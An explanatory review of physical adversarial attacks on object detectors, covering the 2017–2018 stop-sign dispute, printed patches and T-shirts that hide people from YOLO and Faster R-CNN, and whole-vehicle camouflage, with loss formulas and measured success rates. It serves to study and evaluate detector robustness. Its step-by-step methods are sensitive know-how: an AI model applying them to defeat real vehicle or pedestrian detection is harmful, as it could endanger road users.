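# Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors When the Target Is Seen in Many Frames, from Many Angles and by Several Sensors

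## What a physical attack on a detector is, and why viewpoint matters

A physical adversarial attack on an object detector is a pattern that an attacker computes and then prints or paints on a real object so that the detector fails to detect it correctly. Object detectors are machine-learning models that find things in camera images, such as a stop sign at a junction, a pedestrian, or a vehicle in a drone's video. The attacker changes only the scene in front of the camera, not the camera or its software. Much of the early work used stop signs, which are flat, easy to print and important for safety.

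Researchers have scored most such patterns one image at a time. But a car driving toward a sign takes hundreds of pictures of it, each from a slightly different distance and angle, and the pattern on the sign cannot change between them. In 2017 it was an open question whether one fixed pattern could keep working through all of those views. Researchers still pose the question in the form it took during a brief dispute about stop signs.

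### How a detector works

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, while a detector has to find each object in the scene, draw a box around it and name it. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) describe how this works in YOLO v2, a fast detector that was a standard target at the time. YOLO v2 lays a grid of 19 by 19 cells over the image and proposes five boxes per cell, which makes 1,805 candidate boxes per frame. For each box, the network outputs a position and size, a confidence that the box holds an object, and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The software multiplies the confidence by the probability of the most likely kind and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold, 0.25 by default. A box with a confidence of 0.6 and a stop-sign probability of 0.7 scores 0.42 and is kept. The software then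 removes near-duplicate boxes.

Faster R-CNN, the other detector in the dispute, works in two stages. One network proposes regions that might contain an object, and a second network classifies each region. A single sign usually falls inside several proposed regions of different sizes and shapes.

This is why hiding an object from a detector is harder than changing a classifier's label. Against a classifier, the attacker needs one wrong label to overtake the right one in a single list. Against a detector, every candidate box for the object has to stay below the threshold, since one surviving box is enough for the detector to report the sign. Eykholt and colleagues therefore had their algorithm minimize the quantity

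J = max P(*s*, *b*, stop sign), over all cells *s* and boxes *b*,

which is the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the frame. The boxes that matter also change. As the sign drifts across the image it passes into other grid cells, where other weights in the network do the work, so a pattern that silences the boxes in one place may do nothing in another. The US standards agency NIST (2025) likewise explains the greater difficulty of evading detectors by the many boxes, at different scales, that an attack must defeat.

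### Kinds of attack and measures of success

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, distinguish two aims. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. The attacker has an advantage in an appearing attack because only one of the detector's boxes has to score above the threshold.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model, though they may be able to feed it images and see its outputs. They can also use transfer, which means computing the pattern on a model they have and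 hoping it also works on the target model.

The simplest measure of a hiding attack is its per-frame success rate, the share of single images in which the detector misses the object. The other common measure is average precision (AP), a standard measure of detector performance. Testers gradually lower the threshold and record precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) against recall (the share of real objects found). AP is the average precision over the whole range of recall. A box usually counts as right if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. The stronger the hiding attack, the lower the AP for the patterned object. Both measures ignore the order of the images, so neither shows whether the misses were consecutive or scattered among detections. System-level success, where the attack changes what the whole system does, for example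 by making a car fail to stop, has to be tested separately.

### Seeing the same object more than once

Multi-view sensing means observing the same object more than once, in one of three ways. A moving camera records many frames, and a tracker can link the detections in them. Several cameras, or one that circles the object, can see it from different angles. A vehicle may also carry other kinds of sensors and combine their readings with the camera's, which is called sensor fusion. LiDAR times the return of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves, in coarser detail, and also measures speed. A thermal camera forms an image from the infrared radiation that objects give off.

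As a car approaches a sign, its camera captures many frames from changing distances and angles. Zhao and colleagues note that a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 meters to brake on a dry road, so a pattern meant to make it run a stop sign has to work at that distance and keep working as the sign grows in the image and moves to one side. They say it must work in "most, if not all" of the frames. Earlier attacks on detectors had worked at no more than 12 meters and 15 degrees off center.

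### The stop-sign dispute of 2017 and 2018

By early 2017, researchers had shown that adversarial images could still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed once each from close by. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) at the University of Illinois objected that a car's camera does not take a single close-up of each sign. They cropped the stop signs out of 100 photographs taken from a car and computed three altered versions of each with three standard methods. They then printed the originals and altered versions on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. At that print size, these distances correspond to seeing a real sign from a few meters away.

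At 0.5 meters YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints and only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 meters the figures were 28% and 27%, and the effect had vanished. Coarser patterns, computed against a traffic-sign classifier, kept their effect at the longer distance. They cut YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at the short distance and from 30% to 7% at the longer one. Each pattern seemed to have a distance at which it worked best. The group then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove a car toward it while running YOLO. YOLO labeled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise its results for altered and unaltered prints were about the same. Lu and colleagues concluded that a simple majority vote over recent frames would protect a car, and that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

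The paper's title overstates what the experiment showed. None of the three methods tried to make a pattern that would work at more than one distance, so their failure to do so does not settle whether such a pattern exists. The group acknowledged that its attack needlessly targeted parts of YOLO's output unrelated to stop signs. It tested angle only in one small trial at about 20 centimeters. At 1.5 meters, YOLO missed most of the clean prints too, so an attack had few detections to prevent.

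*Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), a post from the AI company OpenAI, answered the first of these points within days. It confirmed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. A classifier took one altered picture of a cat for a desktop computer, but recognized the cat again after a zoom of 0.2%. Athalye then optimized the picture over random rescalings, rotations and shifts, an approach now known as expectation over transformation (EOT), and the classifier labeled it a desktop computer under all of them. The fragility therefore came from how people had been computing the patterns, though the target here was still a classifier rather than a detector.

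The stickers that made the dispute famous also targeted a classifier. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car. The researchers cropped each frame to the sign by hand before classifying it, and they stated that detectors were outside the paper's scope.

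Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same images and videos. Both detectors found every sign in the still images, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as the real ones. The researchers gave no frame counts because, they argued, effects so strong need no statistics. Their more lasting contribution is the explanation that cropping tightly to the sign and resizing the crop removes most of the variation in scale and slant that was supposed to make the task hard. A detector also places its boxes loosely (the usual AP score accepts any box that passes the half-overlap test), so the pattern reaches the classifying stage shifted and rescaled by varying amounts, along with some of the background.

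Lu and colleagues also pointed out that adversarial images must be rare among natural ones, or classifiers would not be accurate. A pattern that works over a range of distances and of angles in two directions needs a three-dimensional set of such images, all close together, and it is hard to see why a network's errors would match the movements of a camera so closely. They thought it more likely that the cropping had removed the problem, but they claimed only that no one had yet shown a detector fooled in this way, not that it was impossible. The other team later tried looser, partly random crops. The classifier still read the stickered sign as the speed limit 70% of the time, and as something other than a stop sign 90% of the time, so the tight cropping explained only part of the attack's success.

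By December both camps were attacking detectors directly. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, showed a video in which YOLO v2 recognized a stickered sign only when the camera was close to it, which they argued was too late for a car to brake. The note did not disclose the algorithm. In the same month, three of the four doubters reported a successful attack. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, computed patterns that lowered the stop-sign score across frames from many approach videos. When they pasted the patterns into video digitally, Faster R-CNN missed the sign almost completely. The first two printed signs had almost no effect. Faster R-CNN found them in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for a smaller real sign nearby. Only the third, which altered the sign drastically,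 had a clear effect, with the printed sign found in 37% of frames and the real one in 74%. That effect depended on the background. The detector found a bright print of the third sign in only 1 of 35 frames in front of trees, but in 22 of 24 frames in front of the sky and at close range.

Eykholt and colleagues' full reply, published in 2018, partly supported the doubters' reasoning. In early trials, the patterns failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the image. The team therefore had the algorithm place and rotate the sign at random in each round of optimization. They also penalized abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, because blocky patterns lost their effect with distance. They tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, filming from 30 feet (about 9 meters) away until the sign left the picture. They computed the patterns on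 YOLO v2, so the results for Faster R-CNN show how well the attack transfers to another detector.

| Detector | Pattern | Frames without a detected stop sign, indoors | The same, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) |
| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
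| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

These rates probably overstate the attack's success somewhat. They count every frame without a detection as a success, including frames in which the detector would have missed a clean sign too. The team also ran Faster R-CNN at its default threshold of 80%, which makes misses more likely. However, when Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the YOLO attack for the same model and distances in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, they measured 60.5%, close to the original paper's 63.5%.

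The cleanest evidence from the period came from *ShapeShifter* (2018), in which Chen, Cornelius and colleagues used EOT to design three printed stop signs to fool Faster R-CNN. They stood each one beside a real stop sign in a parking lot and recorded the pair on a phone while driving toward it from about 200 feet away. At a detection threshold of 30%, Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame but recognized the altered ones as stop signs in only one of 1,217 frames. Because it detected the real sign in the same frames, neither poor light nor distance can explain the misses. But indoors, at 5 feet and 60 degrees off center, the detector recognized all three altered signs, because Chen and colleagues had not simulated the distortion of such steep views. They also tested one of the signs, designed simply to be missed or mislabeled, on seven other detectors, and six of them recognized it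 in all 15 test photographs.

The doubters were right that a pattern computed for one view, or for a classifier, does not carry over to a detector on a moving car, but wrong to suspect that no pattern could fool one. Eykholt and colleagues pointed out that their patterns fooled YOLO in most frames, so a car that relied on the majority of frames would miss the sign. But in the outdoor sticker test YOLO still found the sign in 84 of 230 frames, so a car that needed only one or two good sightings would have stopped. Neither team had tested the software that turns detections into braking, and Eykholt and colleagues listed this among the open questions.

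## How a printed patch is computed

Developers train a detector by showing it images and adjusting its internal weights until its outputs are correct. To compute an adversarial patch, an attacker keeps those weights fixed and instead changes part of the image until the detector makes a mistake. The attacker does this on a computer before printing anything, and normally needs white-box access to a detector, either the target itself or a stand-in for it.

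### The optimization loop

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, describe how they designed a cardboard patch, about 40 centimeters square, that a person holds in front of the body to hide from the YOLO v2 detector. They first ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians to get a box around each person. The patch began as random noise. In each round, the program rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, changed its brightness and contrast, added noise, and pasted it at a fixed position in every box. It then ran the detector on the altered photographs and recorded the detector's remaining confidence that people were there.

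That confidence is the loss, the number the program tries to lower. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, works backward from the loss through the detector and the pasting step to the patch. It calculates whether raising or lowering each color value of each pixel slightly would reduce the loss. This calculation requires every operation between the patch and the loss to be differentiable. The program then changes all the pixels slightly, draws new random transformations and repeats the process. Because the detector supplies its own boxes, an attacker can use any footage for training, including footage from the scene where the patch will be used.

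In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues ran a similar loop on 10,000 photographs. Their patch measured 250 by 150 pixels, so the program had 112,500 color values to adjust.

How well a patch hides a person depends heavily on which of YOLO v2's scores the program lowers. Thys and colleagues tried the person score, the object score (the confidence that a box holds anything), and the product of the two. They then pasted the finished patches into test photographs and measured the share of previously detected people that YOLO v2 still detected. It detected 87% with a patch of random noise, 78% with a patch made to lower the person score alone, 39% with one made to lower the product, and 26% with one made to lower the object score alone. Patches that targeted the person score tended to make the detector classify the person as something else. One came to resemble a teddy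 bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

The program also has to deal with many boxes at once. Thys and colleagues lowered the highest score in the image, as Eykholt and colleagues had done for stop signs. Wu and colleagues instead added up a penalty over all candidate boxes,

L = Σ max(*s* + 1, 0)²,

where *s* is a box's score and a positive score means that the detector sees a person there. A box scoring 2 adds 9 to the loss, one scoring −0.5 adds 0.25, and one scoring −3 adds nothing. The patch therefore works on every box that is above the line or close to it, and wastes no effort on boxes that are already well below.

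### Averaging over views

The random transformations are what prepare the patch for a moving camera. Athalye's 2017 blog post had shown the idea on a picture of a cat. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave it a general form and the name expectation over transformation. For a hiding patch, the objective is to find the pattern *p* that minimizes

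E[ L( A(*t*(*p*), *x*) ) ].

Here *x* is a random training photograph, *t* a random transformation, A the step that pastes the transformed patch into the photograph, L the loss computed from the detector's scores, and E the average over all photographs and transformations. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the program estimates it from a new sample at each step. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 rendered views per step.

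The original version of the method was for classifiers and included another term that kept the altered object looking like the unaltered one. Patch designers usually drop this term because a patch covers the surface instead of imitating it. To test the method, the team 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. An image classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 of the photographs. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labeled as one in 59 of 100.

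The attacker chooses the range of transformations, and the usual choices have changed little. *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2019), on printed clothing, varied brightness by 0.1 either way on a scale from 0 to 1 and contrast between 0.8 and 1.2. *Vision Transformers* (2025) used the same two ranges, along with rotations of up to 20 degrees, sizes from 25% to 125% of the original and shearing to imitate oblique views. These round numbers were not measured from the movement of any particular camera, although for a road sign the attacker can work out the sizes from the way a car approaches it.

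### Smoothness and printable colors

Left to itself, the optimization tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that a printer cannot reproduce and a camera cannot resolve. Attackers therefore add penalties to the loss. Thys and colleagues minimized

L = L(detector) + α · NPS + β · TV,

with the weights α and β set by trial.

TV, for total variation, measures how much neighboring pixels differ:

TV = Σ √[ (*p*(i, j) − *p*(i+1, j))² + (*p*(i, j) − *p*(i, j+1))² ].

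A row of pixels that alternates between black and white gets a high TV penalty, while a gradual fade from black to white gets a low one. From a distance, a camera blends the alternating pixels into gray and loses whatever the pattern encoded there. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured the effect of the penalty. With a penalty weight of 1, their pattern succeeded in 82% of digital test frames but only 51% of frames filmed with a real shirt. With a weight of 3, the digital rate fell to 74% and the filmed rate rose to 57%. Wu and colleagues had another reason for a small TV penalty. Their program shrinks a high-resolution patch to fit each person, so some pixels hardly ever affect the result, and the penalty ties those pixels to their neighbors.

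NPS, the non-printability score, adds up the distance from each pixel's color to the nearest color in a list that a printer can produce:

NPS = Σ min |*p*(i, j) − *c*|, over all printable colors *c*.

The non-printability score (NPS) steers the patch away from colors that a printer can't reproduce accurately. Xu and colleagues found that its weight was hard to set and that its abrupt changes made optimization harder. They printed a palette of 960 color cells on a T-shirt, photographed it, and fitted a formula that predicts how each digital color will look on the cloth. They then applied this formula to the pattern in every round of optimization, so the detector received the predicted print. The advantage over NPS is that the attacker can use a color that prints badly, as long as the pattern works with the printed color.

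### From cardboard to clothing

Thys and colleagues showed with their cardboard patch that the loop works on people, who vary far more than stop signs do. But the 26% figure comes from pasting the patch digitally into images. The team also filmed people holding a printed copy, and reported only that it seemed to work quite well when held in the right position.

Cloth is harder, because it folds as the wearer moves. To capture those folds, Xu and colleagues filmed people walking in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard and tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame. They fitted smooth warps, called thin plate splines, to these movements and added the warps to the random transformations in the loop. They compared three patterns on shirts of the same style, including one made by running the code of Thys and colleagues on the new training videos. At the threshold they used, both detectors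 found more than 97% of people in normal clothes, so very few of the misses below would have happened without the patterns.

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLO v2, digital | YOLO v2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, without cloth warps | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with cloth warps | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

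The entries are per-frame success rates. Modeling the cloth raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points in the filmed tests. YOLO v2 still detected the wearer of the best shirt in 43% of frames, and in more than half of the outdoor ones. Sitting down cut the success rate to 32% because the pose hides part of the print.

Wu and colleagues tested sweatshirts in the same period and got a similar result, with about 50% success against YOLO v2 and much less against other detectors. They showed that a patch does more than cover part of the person. Plain gray patches pasted onto people in digital images lowered YOLO v2's AP from 63.6 to 48.0, while their best patch lowered it to 10.7. A printed poster of the pattern also did poorly when held upside down.

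The two teams disagree about cloth warps. Wu and colleagues also tried them, but their patch got worse, both digitally and in print, which they blamed on the harder optimization. A likely reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues used warps measured on a real shirt, while Wu and colleagues crumpled the patch at random, so their pattern had to work in many shapes that cloth never takes.

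*AdvReal* (2025), from a group at Beihang University, extends the simulation by optimizing the patch on two kinds of images at once: ordinary photographs with flat patches pasted on, and traffic scenes containing rendered three-dimensional people in patterned clothes. The program estimates where the fabric is under the most stress, places control points there, and moves them at random within limits so that the folds look natural. It also matches the brightness and contrast of each rendered person to the background. The loss adds the detector's confidence on both kinds of images to a TV term.

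The paper's abstract reports an average success rate of 70.13% against YOLO v12 "in physical scenarios", compared with 21.65% for T-SEA, a 2023 method designed for transfer between detectors. Both figures in fact come from the rendered tests, with patches computed on YOLO v2. They measure transfer to a newer detector in simulation. For the trials at set distances with real clothing, which carried 14 printed patches across shirt and trousers, the group used YOLO v5, and there the gap to T-SEA mostly disappears:

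| Pattern on real clothing | Good light: 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | Poor light: 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 8% | 100% | 28% | 14% |
| T-SEA | 84% | 94% | 81% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| *AdvReal*, computed on YOLO v2 | 81% | 93% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 34% |
| *AdvReal*, computed on Faster R-CNN | 100% | 100% | 92% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is based on about 37 pictures, all taken from at most 4 meters away. Even so, the older T-shirt pattern does much worse at 4 meters than at 2, while the better versions of AdvReal do not.

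The definition of success also makes the attacks look more effective than they are. *AdvReal* counts an attack as successful if the detector's box overlaps the true one by less than half, so a box around someone's legs counts as a miss. In digital tests on Faster R-CNN, with a patch computed on that same detector, the success rate was 99.6% at this threshold but 6.7% when the threshold was a tenth. For YOLO v2 the figures were 86.8% and 45.0%. In nearly all the Faster R-CNN images, the detector still reported a person in roughly the right place but drew the box badly. That lowers its AP, but a car that brakes for any person detected in its path would still brake.

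### What happens when the camera moves to the side

Most of the patches so far face the camera. A flat patch seen from the side looks narrower, and the geometry is simple enough to work out. A camera with focal length *f* (in pixels) places a point at sideways position X and distance Z at *f*X/Z in the image. Take a patch of width *w* at distance *d*, turned by an angle θ from facing the camera. Its edges lie (*w*/2)cos θ to either side of the center. One edge is (*w*/2)sin θ closer than the center and the other is farther by the same amount. The width in the image is therefore

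*f* · *w* · cos θ · *d* / (*d*² − (*w*²/4) sin² θ),

which is almost exactly *f* · *w* · cos θ / *d* once the patch is several times its own width away.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 40-centimeter patch 5 meters away is 80 pixels wide when seen from the front. Its width falls to 75 pixels at 20 degrees, 69 at 30 degrees, 40 at 60 degrees and 27 at 70 degrees. The height stays at 80 pixels because turning the patch squeezes it in only one direction, whereas moving it farther away shrinks it evenly. Rotating and rescaling a flat picture therefore does not prepare a pattern for being seen at an angle.

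How much this matters depends on where the camera is. If a sign facing down the road is 3 meters to the side of a car's path, the car's camera sees it at about 9 degrees from 20 meters away and 31 degrees from 5 meters. The angle reaches 60 degrees only in the last 2 meters, long after the car should have braked. A surveillance camera or a drone may see the patch from the side the whole time.

Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, measured the effect in simulation, using patches meant to make an image classifier report a chosen object. They computed some patches only for the frontal view and others for angles of up to 20, 40 or 60 degrees, then tested them all at angles from frontal to edge-on. Success fell sharply near 60 degrees and reached zero by 70 degrees in almost every case, even for patches computed for steep views. Training over a wider range still helped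 within that limit. For the five target objects that were easiest to imitate, average success over all angles rose from 0.34 with frontal training to 0.52 with the widest range. A patch that always worked up to 60 degrees and never beyond would have scored 0.67.

Patches against person detectors seem to lose their effect at smaller angles. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt worked well up to 20 degrees but much less well at 30, where a flat print would look only 13% narrower. A shirt also curves around the body, so part of the print disappears from view. *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (2021) took patches computed without any variation in viewing angle and projected them into the views of other cameras. The patches lost up to half their effect on a public set of pedestrian images, and between half and nearly all of it on the researchers' own set. Even the clothes from *AdvReal*, with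 patches on the sleeves and trouser legs, worked less well from the side than from the front and back. Patterns that wrap around a whole vehicle or person are meant to avoid this problem, since some part of them always faces the camera.

### The cost of covering more views

An attacker could respond by widening the range of transformations, but the same pixels then have to work in every view, and what helps in one may hurt in another. For example, if a pixel works best at a brightness of 0.2 from the front and 0.8 from 30 degrees, and the loss grows with the square of the error, the best single value is 0.5, which is off by 0.3 in both views. The more the ideal values differ between views, the worse the compromise works in each.

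The general statement, with L(*p*, *t*) as the loss of pattern *p* in view *t*, is

E[ min L(*p*, *t*) ] ≤ min E[ L(*p*, *t*) ],

where each minimum is over patterns and each average over views. On the left, the attacker may use a new pattern for every view, and on the right, one pattern has to do for all of them. The two sides are equal only if some pattern is the best possible in practically every view. Athalye and colleagues had noticed the same cost in another form: the more transformations an altered image had to survive, the more they had to alter it. A patch can already use any colors it likes, so unless it grows larger, it pays in effectiveness instead.

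Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, tested patches on classifiers, turning each patch in its own plane like a steering wheel. Patches computed for a wider range of rotations worked better on average but less well at their best angle. They suggest that areas of the patch compete with one another at particular angles, and that averaging over many angles produces a pattern that works acceptably at all of them but is not excellent at any. In the later tests by Lennon and colleagues, patches computed without rotation succeeded almost 100% of the time when upright but failed as soon as they turned. For target objects of medium difficulty, patches computed for a full circle of rotations succeeded between 40% and 80% of the time at every rotation.

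The compromise can also be uneven, because EOT optimizes the average across views, and a patch can do badly from a difficult view if it does well enough from the easy ones. Xu and colleagues had the same problem with two detectors instead of two views. A pattern computed for the average of both succeeded in 60% of digital frames against YOLO v2 and 32% against Faster R-CNN. When they gave more weight to whichever detector was harder to fool, the rates became 53% and 47%. An attacker who has to stay hidden through a whole approach would presumably want to give more weight to difficult angles.

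### Learning a word instead of a pattern

*AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025) widened the range of angles in a different way, though for an appearing attack. It built on earlier work that prompts an image generator for odd stop signs, such as a blue square one, which detectors still report as stop signs. Many of these pictures fool a detector only from the front. Prompting the generator for a sign "detectable at multiple angles in all directions" made the pictures worse.

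Ji and colleagues therefore had a program learn a new word for the generator's vocabulary. In each round, the generator draws a sign from a prompt containing the word, the program distorts the picture to imitate one of nine viewing angles between −75 and 75 degrees, and YOLO v5 scores the result. The loss is positive when the detector's confidence that it sees a stop sign is below 0.8. This is still optimization over transformations, but the program uses the gradient to adjust the numbers that represent the word, and the generator produces the pixels from those numbers.

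For the physical test, the team printed the pictures on ordinary office paper and photographed them beside a road at 15 angles, from −70 to 70 degrees. Adding the word to the prompts raised the average success rate across all angles and five detectors from 28% to 52% for one existing method and from 23% to 66% for another. The improvement also held for detectors that were not used in training. With the better method, the rate for YOLO v10 rose from 10% to 56%.

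For comparison, Ji and colleagues also adjusted pixels directly. These patches worked at the nine training angles but poorly at the angles in between. The gaps probably have more to do with using only nine angles than with adjusting pixels, because Lennon and colleagues drew their angles from a continuous range and saw no such gaps. Patches made by adjusting the word may hold up better because the word can only steer the generator toward pictures it would plausibly produce, which leaves less room to exploit the nine training views.

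Ji and colleagues varied the angle only horizontally, so their results do not cover a camera looking down from a pole or a drone. The results also do not carry over to patches that hide an object. A fake sign needs only one high-scoring box and can use features that detectors already associate with stop signs from every side, whereas a hiding patch has to work against the features of the object it sits on.

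## Patterns that cover a whole vehicle or person

A flat print can cover the one face of a stop sign that matters, but a car or a person can be seen from many sides. A patch on a car's hood, for example, disappears from view when the camera moves behind the car. Attackers have therefore turned to adversarial camouflage, a computed pattern that covers most or all of an object's surface.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, measured the effect of extra coverage. They took DAS, an earlier pattern that covers only a car's roof, hood and doors, and recomputed it for the whole body. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, Faster R-CNN correctly detected the plain car in 86% of images, the partly covered car in 62% and the fully covered one in 51%. On a toy car with printed patterns, which they photographed 144 times from eight directions, the figures were 89%, 65% and 43%. The extra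 coverage had little effect on YOLO v5, which detected the toy car in every picture with the partial pattern and in 94% with the full one. The team's own whole-body pattern, FCA (full-coverage camouflage attack), lowered this to 65%. Its loss is designed for attacking detectors, whereas DAS was mainly an attack on classifiers.

Coverage matters more for clothing. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) repeated existing patches across a whole outfit in simulated images. Against YOLO v5, this raised the success rate of the patch by Thys and colleagues from 13% to 62%, T-SEA's from 41% to 95%, and *AdvReal*'s from 73% to 97%. A random camouflage pattern with no optimization scored 13%, the same as the single patch by Thys and colleagues.

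### Computing the paint

To compute a flat patch, a program can paste a picture into photographs. A pattern for a curved body needs a 3D model. The model's shape is a mesh, a surface made of many small triangles. Its paint is a texture map, a flat image with coordinates that tie each point on the mesh to a point in the image, much as a sewing pattern lays a garment out flat. A renderer takes the mesh, the texture and a camera position and produces a picture of the object. The program then sets that picture into a scene:

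I = m · R(M, T; θ) + (1 − m) · B.

Here R is the renderer, M the mesh, T the texture, θ the camera's position and direction, and B a background image, usually from a simulator. The mask m is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. The program adjusts T by expectation over transformation, as it does for a flat patch, but the camera now moves around a solid object.

The renderer has to be differentiable for this to work. A game engine produces convincing pictures but does not calculate how each pixel would change if the paint changed. Early researchers got around this by training a second network to imitate the engine and the detector, or by trying out many patterns with a genetic algorithm. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DTA*, note that both workarounds gave weaker attacks. With a differentiable renderer, the program can calculate the correction for each texture point *u* directly:

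∂L/∂T(*u*) = Σ ∂L/∂I(*p*) · ∂I(*p*)/∂T(*u*), summed over all pixels *p*.

The first factor comes from the detector by backpropagation. The second comes from the renderer and measures how much of pixel *p*'s color comes from texture point *u*. If a pixel takes 70% of its color from one texture point and 30% from the next, those points receive 70% and 30% of the pixel's correction. Points on the far side of the car aren't in the image and receive no correction, so the program has to keep moving the camera around the car to optimize all of the paint. When the car is in view of several cameras at once, the program also needs the car's position relative to each of them. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) makes this change to attack multi-camera models.

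FCA used this method on 12,500 training images from CARLA and painted everything except the glass, tires and lights. Its loss combines three quantities from YOLO v3: the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, the object score, and the score for "car". Thys and colleagues had found that lowering the object score alone hid people best. In FCA this worked worst, succeeding 46% of the time against YOLO v5, compared with 83% for lowering the car score alone and 88% for the full loss. These figures measure transfer from YOLO v3 to YOLO v5 and count a car that the detector labels as something else as a success, which may partly explain the difference.

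### What the later methods changed

FCA's renderer drew the car separately from its surroundings, without realistic shadows or reflections. Patterns designed this way can fail in a more realistic scene. In one example from *ACTIVE*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) rebuilt a whole scene in Unreal Engine 4, a game engine. The detector had missed the car with the FCA pattern in the original images, but it recognized the car normally in the rebuilt scene.

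Their earlier method, DTA, was also an attempt to combine the engine's realism with usable gradients. In DTA, a neural network takes the engine's picture of a car in one flat color and extracts how the scene alters the paint, for instance where a shadow darkens it. The network then applies these changes to any other pattern using differentiable operations: addition, subtraction and multiplication. DTA also repeats one small pattern over the whole car, which makes the car look similar from different angles and means the pattern doesn't have to line up with particular body panels.

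DTA projected the pattern as if onto a flat sheet, which distorts it on curved panels. ACTIVE instead uses triplanar mapping, which projects the pattern from three directions and places it according to the direction each part of the surface faces. Since this does not depend on the texture map of a particular car, Suryanto and colleagues could optimize one pattern on five car models and test it on five others. They also changed the loss. For every box that overlaps the car by more than half, it multiplies the object score by the highest score for any class, and it penalizes the largest product, *n*, by −log(1 − *n*). The penalty is 2.30 for a product of 0.9 and 0.11 for a product of 0.1. A pattern that only makes the detector label the car a "truck" therefore does not reduce the penalty, because the detector would still report an object there.

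RAUCA, a 2024 method, added weather to the conditions under which the program optimizes the paint. According to *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), it handles varied lighting and weather with a network that extracts features of the environment. *PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targets an earlier stage of the detector, the encoder that turns an image into numerical features. It pushes the features of a painted car toward those of the same kind of scene without a car.

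In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) kept the renderer and changed how the program updates the paint. One of the two faults they identified was uneven sampling of the texture. A nearby car fills many pixels, so most of its visible texture receives a correction, but a distant car fills few, so the renderer samples its texture only at scattered points. Their gradient calibration copies each sampled point's correction to unsampled neighbors within a set radius.

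The other fault is that views can pull the same paint in opposite directions. The program sorts the views by loss, hardest first, and removes from each gradient whatever lies along the ones before it. For two views with gradients g₁ (the harder) and g₂, it replaces g₂ with

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂ · g₁ / |g₁|²) g₁

and averages g₁ and g₂′. Suppose the paint has only two adjustable values, with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). A plain average is (0.1, 0.3), so the views nearly cancel in the first value. The method turns g₂ into (0, 0.6), and the average becomes (0.5, 0.3). A small step now lowers the loss in the harder view five times as fast, but raises it in the easier one. The conflict remains, and the method resolves it in favor of the view where the attack is doing worst. Copying corrections to neighbors contributed more to the final result. Against YOLO v3 it cut the average AP from 11.75% to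 3.45% on its own, while sorting and separating the views cut it to 8.63%. With both, it was 2.16%.

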